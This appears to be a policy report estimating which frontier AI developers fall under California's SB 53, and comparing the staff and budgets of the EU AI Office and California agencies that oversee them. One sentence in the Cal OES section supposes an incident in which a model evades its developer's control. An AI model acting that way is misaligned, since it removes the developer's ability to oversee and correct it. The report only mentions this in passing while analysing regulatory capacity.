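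xAI (2025) updated its own framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. The document includes a statement that it complies with the California act and reproduces the statute's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) said the framework explains how its practices align with legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI was late, because it already had a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and SB 53 doesn't require a company to write a new document or name the law in it.

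Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated on 17 April, is harder to interpret. Its overview refers to Google's own AI principles and doesn't mention SB 53. However, Google explains how it decides whether a new version of a model involves a "substantial modification", which is almost exactly what SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain. The framework also uses "high-impact capabilities", a term from the EU's AI Act. Google's staff probably had both laws in mind, though the wording alone doesn't prove it.

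A framework that doesn't cite the law is weak evidence that the law covers its developer, because the main developers were publishing such documents before they had to, as the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings. The lack of a new framework is also weak evidence that a developer isn't covered, since an older policy may satisfy the law. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to publish a framework, so frameworks can't be used to identify them.

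### The count by company

The table shows how likely it is that each company is covered as a large frontier developer. "Certain" means that the company has published a framework that refers to the California act. "Probable" means that other evidence points clearly towards coverage, and "doubtful" means that it doesn't.

| Company | Evidence of a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Published framework | Verdict |
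|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 | Implied by its framework | December 2025, cites the act | Certain |
| OpenAI | The United States Studies Centre names it | Yes | May 2026, cites the act | Certain |
| Anthropic | Implied by its framework | Yes | December 2025, cites the act | Certain |
| Google | Has the hardware; Brookings names its laboratory | Yes | April 2026, overview doesn't cite the act | Probable |
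| Meta | Has the hardware; Llama 3 405B reached an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | None found that cites the act | Probable |
| Microsoft | Has the hardware; Brookings names it | Yes | None found that cites the act | Doubtful |
| Amazon | No estimate found | Yes | None found that cites the act | Doubtful |
| NVIDIA | Has the hardware, but no estimate found | Yes | None found that cites the act | Doubtful |
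| ByteDance | Has the hardware, but no estimate found | Yes | None found that cites the act | Doubtful |
| DeepSeek | No estimate found | Unclear | None found that cites the act | Doubtful |
| Mistral | No estimate found | Unclear | None found that cites the act | Doubtful |

The notes on hardware come from Epoch AI's 2025 review, a search for models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A company with enough chips to pass that threshold in 2025 didn't necessarily have enough to pass 10^26, or may not have used them to do so.

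Meta's case is stronger than Microsoft's because Meta had already trained a very large model. It would need only about 2.6 times the compute of Llama 3 405B, which it released in 2024, to cross California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee's September analysis cites a projection from the International AI Safety Report that some models would use roughly 100 times as much compute by 2026 as in 2023. The original GPT-4, released in 2023, was already above 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 100 times as much compute would be above 10^27. The projection covers only some models, but it would be surprising if neither Google nor Meta had trained one above 10^26 by now.

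Three companies certainly qualify and two probably do, for a count of five. If Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA all qualify too, the count rises to eight. This range of five to eight matches Brookings' range but supports it only modestly, because the evidence on Google and Microsoft includes Brookings' own list.

We found no company that is clearly a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded start-up could fit that description without outsiders knowing, especially if it is still training its first large model.

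### Cases that test the definitions

The number of developers California's law covers can stay the same when the number of models it covers changes. For example, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 took less than 10^26 operations, it isn't a frontier model, and SB 53 didn't require a transparency report for it, even though it was OpenAI's flagship and more capable than GPT-4.5. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer as long as it had trained, or begun to train, any other model above that threshold.

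It is unclear whether the law reaches foreign developers such as DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights for anyone to download. SB 53's definitions don't require a developer to have an office or sell anything in California, and the law makes no exception for open-weight models. Offering weights for download appears to count as deployment, which the statute defines as making a frontier model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

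If DeepSeek trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would legally be a frontier developer, but the Attorney General might find it very hard to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in California. The state would also have trouble establishing how much compute DeepSeek had used, because SB 53 doesn't let it demand that information. A Californian company that downloaded and adapted the model wouldn't take over DeepSeek's duties unless it used more than 10^26 operations itself.

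It is unclear whether the French developer Mistral belongs even in the EU's count, and California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. If Mistral did train a model above California's threshold, its tier under the law would depend on its revenue and that of any affiliates.

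## The staff and budget of the EU AI Office

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, about half of whom supervised AI companies. A Commission official told Soares that 34 people worked in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit, which oversees the most powerful models. The other 73 worked mostly on research, innovation and policy. Roughly 38 to 72 EU officials therefore oversee models with systemic risk, depending on whether the regulation and compliance unit is counted along with the safety unit.

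The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office in 2027. These were still unconfirmed in early October 2026 because the EU had not yet adopted its 2027 budget.

### The headcounts reported in 2026

Other reports from 2026 give figures from about 35 to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups of people.

| Group | Figures reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole office | 145; more than 140; more than 125 |
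| Compliance and safety units together | 72; 71 |
| Safety unit | 36; 37; 38; about 40; over 40 |
| People who "work on enforcement" | About 35 |

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President in charge of technology policy, told a member of the European Parliament that the whole office had more than 140 staff and its safety unit over 40, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figure of 36 comes from Stan's late-July article *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The figure of 37 comes from tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico's reporting. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, published by Politis, gives the total of 71 for both units.

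The figures of 36, 37 and 38 all date from the same few days and almost certainly describe the same unit. One reporter may have left out the head of unit or someone about to join. Politis' total of 71 is also consistent with these figures, since it is the sum of 34 and 37.

Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit is harder to explain, since it is both earlier and higher. The unit may have lost a few people by July, or her officials may have counted differently. The European Commission's budget documents separate establishment plan posts from external personnel and measure staff in full-time equivalents, so a headcount could include part-timers and external staff that another total leaves out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) says that the New York Times reported about 40 people in the unit in September. That is close to all the other figures, and differences of two or three people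 are probably not meaningful.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. This figure is more likely to mislead, because each of the two units is about that size and she was probably counting only one.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gave the office's total staff as "more than 125" in May 2026. The same figure was already circulating in autumn 2025, so the Commission had probably not updated the page.

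### What the other four units do

The unit for excellence in AI and robotics funds research and development, and coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to build generative AI into European industry. A second unit, AI for societal good, works with other countries on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. According to EUbusiness, the unit for innovation and policy coordination monitors investment and encourages businesses to adopt AI. The fourth unit, which covers AI in health and life science, wasn't among the five that Eunews (2024) described when the Commission announced the office's structure.

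None of these jobs involves checking whether OpenAI or Google has assessed the risks of a new model. The innovation unit comes closest to supervision because it supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems with a regulator overseeing the tests. But sandboxes are a service for companies that want help with the rules, and have little to do with the duties on developers of models with systemic risk. A count of supervisors should leave out all four units.

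It is less clear whether to include the compliance unit. The safety unit identifies the systemic risks of very capable models and works out how to test for and reduce them. The compliance unit contributes to investigations and imposes sanctions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A case against a frontier developer would probably need both engineers to show that a model is dangerous and lawyers to turn their findings into a decision that holds up in court. Counting only the safety unit therefore understates the staff available for a serious case, but counting both units overstates the staff normally available for frontier models, because the compliance unit also has to deal with smaller models, copyright and the Act's other rules.

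### Growth since 2024

The AI Office took about two years to reach the staff size the Commission had announced for its first day. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June, as the Law Society of Ireland reported at the time. An opinion piece in the European Business Review, from about early 2025, put the actual number at around 85, only around 30 of whom worked on the AI Act.

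By May 2025 the office had 100 full-time positions and planned to have 140 by the end of the year, according to Euronews (2025). data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* described a team of "more than 100 experts" a year after the launch. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 the office was still about 15 people short of that total.

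The supervising units seem to have grown faster than the rest of the office. If the 30 people in the opinion piece did the work that the compliance and safety units do now, the staff doing that work has more than doubled to 72, while the whole office has grown by about 70%. The comparison is rough because the author was arguing that the office had too few staff and may have counted narrowly.

### The 38 posts proposed for 2027

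Soares reported on 30 July that the Commission had only proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, and that they depended on the 2027 budget. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) was therefore premature in reporting a day later that the EU "is now expanding" the office to add them. The proposed posts are separate from the safety unit's existing staff, who also numbered 38.

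Politis reported that the Commission had already advertised contract positions in the compliance and safety units, and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. These are presumably the same 38 posts. If all 38 are in those two units and the Commission fills them, the units' combined staff will rise from 72 to 110.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, must adopt the 2027 budget before the end of 2026. The Commission presented its draft in June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*. The latest known stage is the Council's position of 4 September, set out in its *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026).

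The governments cut only €8.55 million from the Commission's own administrative spending, for a translation agency that finances itself, leaving about €4.7 billion. This is mildly good news for the 38 posts. But the Council also wants to take €55 million from Digital Europe, an EU programme that funds AI projects among other things, and to freeze non-salary support spending at the 2026 level in most policy areas. It expects "stable staffing levels" across the EU institutions, so the Commission may have to shrink other teams to staff the AI Office.

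The Council's amounts cover whole programmes and institutions, so they don't show what will happen to a few dozen posts in one office. Parliament must also agree to the final budget.

### Pay, contracts and citizenship

The Commission may be unable to fill a post even when it has the money for it. Transformer found that recent job postings at the office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, taxed at a low rate. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to offer more to someone it particularly wants.

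The type of contract can also put people off. The new positions for 2027 are contract posts. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, quoted by tportal, argues that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

Recruitment takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. AI specialists are in demand, so the best candidates are probably the first to drop out.

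Transformer also reported that all staff must be EU citizens. However, when the Commission chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton for a post with a say in fines on large technology companies, it argued that EU rules let it employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, according to Euronews. She withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from President Macron of France. The rules therefore allow exceptions, but using one to hire officials who investigate American AI companies would risk a similar backlash.

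This leaves a small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that Europe has few AI experts of its own and many of them move to the United States or cities such as London and Paris. The Commission also faces pressure to balance its staff across 27 nationalities, though Baneth thought this was more a political wish than a formal rule.

The office has still hired some capable people. Early recruits to its safety unit included Jan Brauner, formerly of Oxford and the research organisation RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

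The AI Office has had trouble keeping staff. Transformer found that at least two people left it for the British institute in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had evaluated models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left, according to tportal. In a unit of fewer than 40 people, one departure can remove most of what the team knows about a particular risk.

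The British institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, even though it had no AI law to enforce. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and has paid more than normal civil service rates. Pay and citizenship rules therefore probably explain much of the EU AI Office's slow growth, although the British government also gave its institute more money.

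### The senior vacancies

The safety unit had no permanent head from the office's creation in June 2024 until the end of 2025. In the meantime, Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, also looked after the unit. The office published the Code of Practice during this period.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025 that Matthieu Delescluse would take the job, and tportal dates his appointment to January 2026. He had spent two decades on digital policy, including mobile roaming charges, and has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. This inexperience may matter less than it seems, since a unit head has to get decisions through the Commission while others run the tests, but it makes the technical staff below him harder to replace.

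The post of Lead Scientific Adviser, which includes evaluating general-purpose models, stayed empty for longer. Applications closed in December 2024, and a year later Bertuzzi reported that the office still had nobody in the role. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission announced on 31 July 2026 that Alessandro Abate had taken the post. The announcement came about 19 months after applications closed and two days before the enforcement powers were due to take effect.

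### The budget and the safety tender

The only overall figure for the office's budget is €46.5 million, or about $55 million. Transformer took it from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the £100 million (about $135 million) the British institute started with. Transformer doesn't specify which years the €46.5 million covers or whether it includes salaries, so the comparison is only rough.

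If all 125 people on the staff in autumn 2025 had earned $120,000, the top of the advertised range, their pay would have totaled $15 million a year. That is just over a quarter of the €46.5 million if that figure is a yearly budget that includes salaries. If the money has to last several years, much less is left for testing models.

Some of the testing will go to outside contractors. In an FAQ answer about the Act, the European Commission mentions a call for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety. One part of the tender covers the safety and security of AI agents, which can produce text and also take actions such as running software. The answer doesn't give the value of the contracts or name the winners, so it doesn't show how much testing the office can buy.

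Evaluating a frontier model also takes computing power, since evaluators may have to run it thousands of times on difficult tasks. A provider that gives the office access through its own servers can cover much of the computing cost. To test a model independently on its own machines, the office needs many suitable chips. No public figure for the office's computing budget had been found by early October 2026.

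Several other useful numbers also seem to be missing from the public record:

- how the compliance unit divides its time between models with systemic risk and everything else
- how many authorised posts in the two supervising units are vacant
- how many staff the Commission thinks it needs to enforce the rules on general-purpose models

The European Commission estimates that it will need 270 full-time equivalents in 2027 for supervision under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms and search engines. This is almost four times the present staff of the AI Office's two supervising units. The AI Office doesn't necessarily need as many people, because platforms pose different problems, but the estimate shows that the Commission can calculate and publish such a figure.

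### Outside experts

The Scientific Panel's 60 members outnumber the safety unit's staff. They serve two-year terms and have experience in fields such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. They advise on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods. Their advice could help the office most with questions its own staff rarely face, such as whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon.

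But the panel can't do the office's routine work. The Commission still has to send the requests, read the replies and take the decisions.

At the same time, the Commission appointed a separate Advisory Forum with members from universities, civil society and industry. The forum deals with wider questions, such as technical standards, and will do little to help supervise individual models.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, may be of more practical use. Virkkunen told Parliament that ENISA supports the Commission department that the AI Office belongs to. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic has offered the agency access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The EU can therefore draw on specialists who aren't counted among the AI Office's staff, at least on cyberattacks.

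Contracted evaluators could add capacity, but Lawfare warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. In its first formal information requests, sent on 29 August 2026, the office asked some developers about independent external evaluations of their models, according to Mondaq. If the office presses companies to have more of these evaluations done, it may have to compete with them for the same evaluators' time.

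### New work under the Omnibus

The AI Office's staff also have more to do than when the Act was passed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the AI Omnibus, and Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to them on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The amendments have since become law.

The Omnibus gives the office sole responsibility for an AI system (a product built around a model) if the same company made both the system and the model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both conditions, because OpenAI makes both the product and its models, and Uuk notes that the Commission has designated it a very large search engine.

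The Commission's reason for centralising this work was to spare companies from dealing with many national authorities. That is a sensible aim, and centralising also puts the model and the product under the same regulator. But officials who might have been testing models for dangerous capabilities may instead have to check whether a chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine.

The new tasks arrive in stages:

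| Date | What the office has to enforce or run for these systems |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring |
| From 2028 | An EU-level regulatory sandbox |
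| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, where these fall to the office |

Using the powers that come with these systems also takes a lot of staff time. According to Mondaq, the office can inspect a provider's premises and interview people during an investigation. A single inspection could occupy several officials for weeks, including preparation and writing up the findings.

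The 38 posts proposed for 2027 may therefore add fewer than 38 people to the oversight of frontier models. The Commission said it wanted them for its "new enforcement tasks". In November 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and the sandbox. The Commission may have already filled the other 15 posts or decided to cover the work with existing staff, but neither explanation has been confirmed. If the 38 posts are the remainder of that plan, many of the new recruits will supervise products.

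Overseeing ordinary general-purpose models also takes up officials' time. The August requests about copyright and training data went to companies that had neither published a proper summary of that data nor taken part in the office's informal talks. Officials have to check the replies and pursue the companies that don't answer. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. Some complaints may contain useful evidence about frontier developers, but officials will have to read a great many others to find it.

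## The staff and budget behind California's law

The budget California's leaders agreed on in June 2026 includes eleven posts and about $3.2 million for SB 53. Eight of the posts are at the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs. Cal OES, the emergency services office, gets two, and the Department of Technology gets one. The money became available in July, six months after companies' duties under the law began. No public record found by early October shows how many of the posts the agencies have filled.

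| Agency | Posts for SB 53 | 2026-27 | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2,204,000 | $2,137,000 |
| Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 |
| Department of Technology | 1 | $360,000, plus a manager's pay | A manager's pay |
| Total | 11 | About $3.2 million, plus the manager | About $2.8 million, plus the manager |

The exact Department of Justice figures come from the Governor's proposal, which matches the June agreement after rounding. The agreement's summary omits the manager's pay, so the real totals are slightly higher.

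### From the Governor's proposal to the June agreement

Governor Newsom's budget proposal would give the Department of Justice eight positions and $2.2 million in 2026-27, falling to $2.1 million a year after that, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March. The proposal would also give Cal OES two positions and $618,000 a year, bringing the total to ten positions and about $2.8 million in the first year.

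The subcommittee listed both requests among the items it didn't plan to discuss. Its staff recommended holding them open, which means putting off the decision. The Assembly Budget Committee (2026) treated the Justice request the same way at a hearing on 13 April.

The legislature passed its own version of the budget on 15 June, and its leaders announced a deal with Newsom on 26 June. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), dated 27 June, lists the Justice and Cal OES items with the same posts and amounts Newsom had proposed. Senators were due on 29 June to consider AB 111, a bill to amend the budget they had already passed, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Agenda* (2026).

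No copy of the signed budget showing the SB 53 items had been found by early October, but the June agreement very probably took effect with them in it. StateScoop, which covers technology in state government, reported that the Department of Technology had received $1 million for 2026 and $550,000 a year afterwards to modernise its internal operations, including an old billing system. Those amounts match the June agreement, so at least that part of it did not change.

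Even an enacted position only gives an agency permission to employ someone, and vacant posts are common in California's government. The same agreement rejected a plan to abolish about 356 vacant posts in various departments, 118 of them at the Department of Industrial Relations. The Assembly Budget Committee doesn't mention Justice or Cal OES when describing that plan. But the state's fiscal year starts on 1 July, so an agency that waited for the money before advertising a post had only three months to fill it by early October.

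Legislators approved SB 53 in 2025 without an estimate of what it would cost Cal OES. The Newsom administration said late amendments had kept that cost out of the bill's fiscal analysis, probably because they gave Cal OES its role or enlarged it. The Senate committee's staff found that Cal OES's budget requests for new laws, other than its request for SB 53, were roughly in line with earlier estimates, as were those from the Department of Justice.

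The omitted cost was small, since $618,000 is a tiny part of a $351.7 billion budget. But the omission meant that the legislature gave Cal OES the job before anyone had published an estimate of how many people it would need. The figure of two posts first appears in the Governor's request, and the budget committees' agendas don't explain how Cal OES arrived at it.

### What the posts are for

The eight Justice posts are for reviewing whistleblower complaints, writing the yearly report on them, and enforcing the law. The Assembly Budget Committee doesn't break the posts down into lawyers, investigators and support staff. Some are probably support posts, since one of the three posts the department requested for a law on pharmacy benefit managers (the companies that run prescription drug plans for insurers) was for a legal secretary.

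The department also told the committee that it would need outside consultants with deep technical expertise, at an expected cost of $250,000. The cost probably recurs each year, because the department's total falls by only $67,000 after 2026-27. If the consultants are paid from that total, about $1.95 million is left for the eight posts, or $244,000 each, to cover pay, benefits and overheads.

In its request for another new law, on warning labels for social media, the department expected to pay experts in computer science and related fields $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more. At those rates, $250,000 would pay for 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of one person's full-time work. Specialists in frontier AI could well charge more, and in a contested case the department might need the same expert to study the evidence, write a report and testify.

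The department's request for staff to work on illegal online gambling helps show how many SB 53 cases it could run. It asked for two deputy attorneys general, a legal secretary and money for consultants, at about $1.1 million a year. It expected this team to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. The SB 53 budget is twice as large, so at the same rate it would pay for two to four cases at a time if the staff did nothing else. But whistleblower complaints will take up some of their time, and a case about the inner workings of an AI company may be harder than one about an online casino.

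The two Cal OES posts are for setting up channels to receive incident reports and large developers' confidential risk summaries. Companies have had to submit both to the state since January, so Cal OES presumably had to open the channels with existing staff. The funding continues every year, which suggests the two new people will also run the channels and prepare the annual report on incidents.

Neither budget committee's description of the Cal OES posts mentions technical analysis of the submissions. Reading a company's risk summary critically requires understanding how the company tested its model, and it isn't clear that Cal OES is hiring for that skill. The budget works out to $309,000 per post, so it may include software or secure storage as well as salaries.

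Both channels run through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES oversees. Its specialists could help with an incident involving hacking or the theft of a model's weights, but would have less to offer on biological weapons or a model that had evaded its developer's control.

The Department of Technology also received staff and money for its yearly review of the law's definitions. The Assembly Budget Committee lists one permanent information technology manager and a one-time $360,000 for temporary help and consultants in 2026-27.

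This money came late for the first review. The California Department of Technology's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, listed a 1 June deadline for public comments, a month before the fiscal year began, so the department must have planned and run the consultation with existing staff. The new manager and any consultants have had since July to help turn the comments into recommendations, which are due by 1 January 2027.

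The department will have more time but less money for later reviews. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, gives no end date for the yearly review. The money for consultants covers only one year, so unless the legislature adds more, the reviews from 2028 onwards will depend mainly on one manager.

### Ten posts in two very large agencies

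The Governor's budget had 6,093 positions for the Department of Justice and 1,914 for Cal OES. The eight SB 53 positions at Justice are about one in 760, and the two at Cal OES are about one in 960. Using the whole-agency figures to measure California's capacity to oversee AI would overstate it by a factor of several hundred.

Most people in both agencies do work unrelated to the AI law. The Department of Justice runs forensic laboratories, keeps the state's criminal records, checks gun buyers and defends state agencies in court. At Cal OES, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review counts about 641 positions in grants and disaster funding, 533 in emergency management and 257 in public safety communications, which includes the 911 system. Those three programmes account for three quarters of Cal OES staff.

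The part of the Justice Department that protects consumers and the public has twelve sections, on subjects from antitrust to police practices, and none deals specifically with AI. The budget committees don't identify which section the SB 53 staff will join.

Moving staff between subjects is also harder than the totals suggest, because much of the department's money is tied to particular uses. For example, the department already had a section with experience of gambling cases, but special funds pay for most of that section and can't be used to pursue illegal online operators, so the department had to ask for new posts. SB 53's money comes from the General Fund, the state's main account, which has fewer such restrictions.

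A large department is still useful in an emergency. In the year to June 2025, Justice staff spent more than 92,000 hours on work connected with the Trump administration, at a cost of about $20.4 million, and the state later gave the department 44 more positions for that work. If a frontier model caused a disaster, the Attorney General could presumably assign more than eight people to the case. But they would be experienced litigators with little knowledge of AI, and they would start only after the harm had happened, so routine supervision depends on the dedicated posts.

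Money from the General Fund is also at risk, because the legislature can cut it in any year's budget. In April, the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises legislators on spending, warned in its comments on the department's firearms budget that the state's deficits left no capacity for new ongoing commitments. SB 53's eleven posts are such a commitment, though a cheap one. The June agreement reduced the expected deficit for 2029-30 to $8.4 billion, from $23 billion in January.

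Cal OES also received slightly more per year for household pets than for frontier AI. The Governor proposed three positions and $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets in evacuations, and the June agreement includes the money. The pet program has hundreds of local emergency plans to update, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, but the SB 53 request was still modest by the agency's standards.

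### Posts for California's other AI laws

The nearest comparison at Justice is AB 853, which amends the California AI Transparency Act. That act's name resembles SB 53's official title, but it deals with labels and hidden data that show whether AI made or altered a picture, video or recording. Newsom proposed four positions and $1.2 million a year to enforce AB 853. The June agreement includes the $1.2 million, but the Assembly Budget Committee's summary doesn't give the number of positions.

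| | SB 53 | AB 853 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts proposed at Justice | 8 | 4 |
| Cost in 2026-27 | $2,204,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Cost per post | About $276,000 | About $303,000 |
| Source of the money | General Fund | Unfair Competition Law Fund |
| Who has duties | Frontier developers | AI companies, large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices |

The Department of Justice therefore gets twice as many people for SB 53 as for AB 853, although AB 853 covers many more companies. The difference is reasonable because checking whether a platform displays a label is simpler than judging whether a developer has followed its own safety framework.

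To justify the AB 853 posts, the department told legislators that it lacked the legal and technical resources to evaluate AI disclosures or investigate deceptive AI practices on the scale the law required. The new SB 53 staff are therefore unlikely to have many colleagues who specialize in AI.

The two teams could share what they learn, but probably not their budgets. The Unfair Competition Law Fund holds penalties from earlier cases, which the Attorney General can spend on enforcing consumer protection laws. The fund lent the General Fund $280 million over two years, and the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review expected its balance to drop to $1.9 million in 2026-27. Repayment is due around 2027-28, but no date is mandatory.

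Cal OES has a second AI project, under a law called AB 979. Newsom proposed two positions to write a guide for sharing information between AI and cybersecurity specialists, and the June agreement provides $717,000 in the first year and $463,000 in the second. These staff may deal with the same companies as the two SB 53 staff, but they shouldn't count as supervisors of frontier developers because their task is to help defenders cooperate.

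### Outside auditors and other states

California can currently direct only the outside experts it pays as consultants, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to hire auditors. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill calls its approach "very light-touch", and the number of posts, eleven, is consistent with that.

Two California measures from September 2026 could add to this capacity. SB 813 concerns outside verification of AI, and AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. No start date or budget for either could be confirmed by early October. The eleven posts in the June agreement are for SB 53, so the state would need other staff to run a registry or approve verifiers.

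A registry could save the Attorney General's staff some time when they look for a consultant or an expert witness. It wouldn't by itself give auditors access to a frontier developer, because companies could ignore it unless another law required them to hire from it. Outside verification could tell officials much more, but if the verifier reports only to the company, the state still has to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

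In Illinois, SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028. California's officials will have no authority over the auditors, but some companies will probably have to comply with both states' laws. If the findings become public, the California Attorney General's staff can compare them with what a company has published in California. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit that contradicted a company's own account could lead to a case, and California would not have had to pay for the audit. If the findings stay confidential, California will benefit only if Illinois agrees to share them and Illinois law allows it.

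New York's RAISE Act will bring in another state's officials a year earlier, in January 2027. No reliable figure for their number or budget had been found by early October, so they can't be added to a count of people who supervise frontier AI. California also can't assign them work. The practical benefit would come from sharing information, for example if a company reported an incident to New York but not to California. Both states would have to be willing and legally able to exchange reports, and someone in one of the two posts at Cal OES would need time to do it.

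## Whether the staff match the work the laws create

The EU's AI Office probably has enough staff to read what frontier developers send it and question them about it, but probably too few to also test every important model or handle serious incidents at several companies at once. California's posts look sufficient for the work SB 53 gives the state, mainly because there is so little of it.

### The argument from small numbers

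A defender of the two laws could argue in three steps:

1. The threshold leaves only N companies to oversee.
2. Overseeing each company takes X staff-years a year, where a staff-year is one person's full-time work for a year.
3. The regulator has Y staff-years available each year.

The staff match the work if

N × X ≤ Y

The arithmetic is sound, but all three numbers are uncertain. N is an estimated 5 to 15 providers in the EU and 5 to 8 large developers in California. Some of the work also grows with the number of models. Y is smaller than the headcount, because officials take leave, train new colleagues and work on other parts of the law. X is the hardest to estimate, since neither the Commission nor California has published a figure for it.

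Dividing both sides by N gives X ≤ Y ÷ N. The regulator therefore has enough staff as long as each company creates no more work than the number of staff per company can do.

| AI Office staff | Per provider, if there are 5 | Per provider, if there are 15 | Per model, if there are 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both supervising units (72) | 14.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Safety unit only (38) | 7.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

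Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the EU threshold by June 2025, so the real figures per model are lower than those in the last column.

California's budget includes ten posts for overseeing developers, eight at the Department of Justice and two at Cal OES. An eleventh post, at the Department of Technology, is for reviewing the law's definitions. The ten oversight posts come to 2 per developer if the law covers five large developers and 1.25 if it covers eight. For Cal OES alone, the ratios are 0.4 and 0.25. These ratios are only illustrative, because the state has no official count of developers and may not have filled all the posts.

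The ratios don't account for what the staff can do. An engineer who can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks counts the same as a lawyer who can draft a decision, though neither can easily do the other's job. Pisonero Hernández reported that the EU safety unit's technical expertise is particularly in cybersecurity, so the unit may be stronger on hacking than on biological weapons. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento also do different jobs, so the ratios don't show that Brussels oversees each company more than twice as thoroughly as Sacramento does.

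### What the EU rules require of officials

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was developed, and give it to the AI Office on request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities can also ask the office to request this information, so some of its requests will be for other regulators' cases.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents without undue delay. Those that signed the Code of Practice send the office a safety framework and a report on each model. Providers submit their documents through EU SEND, a secure European Commission platform.

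The office can then use three powers, which Lawfare describes as escalating in sequence:

- **Requests for information (Article 91).** The office can demand documents and explanations. Mondaq notes that each request must set out its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines, so someone with legal training has to prepare it.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the replies are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel formally alerts the office to a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through a programming interface, or to the source code, and appoint independent experts to help.
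- **Measures (Article 93).** The office can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes legally binding.

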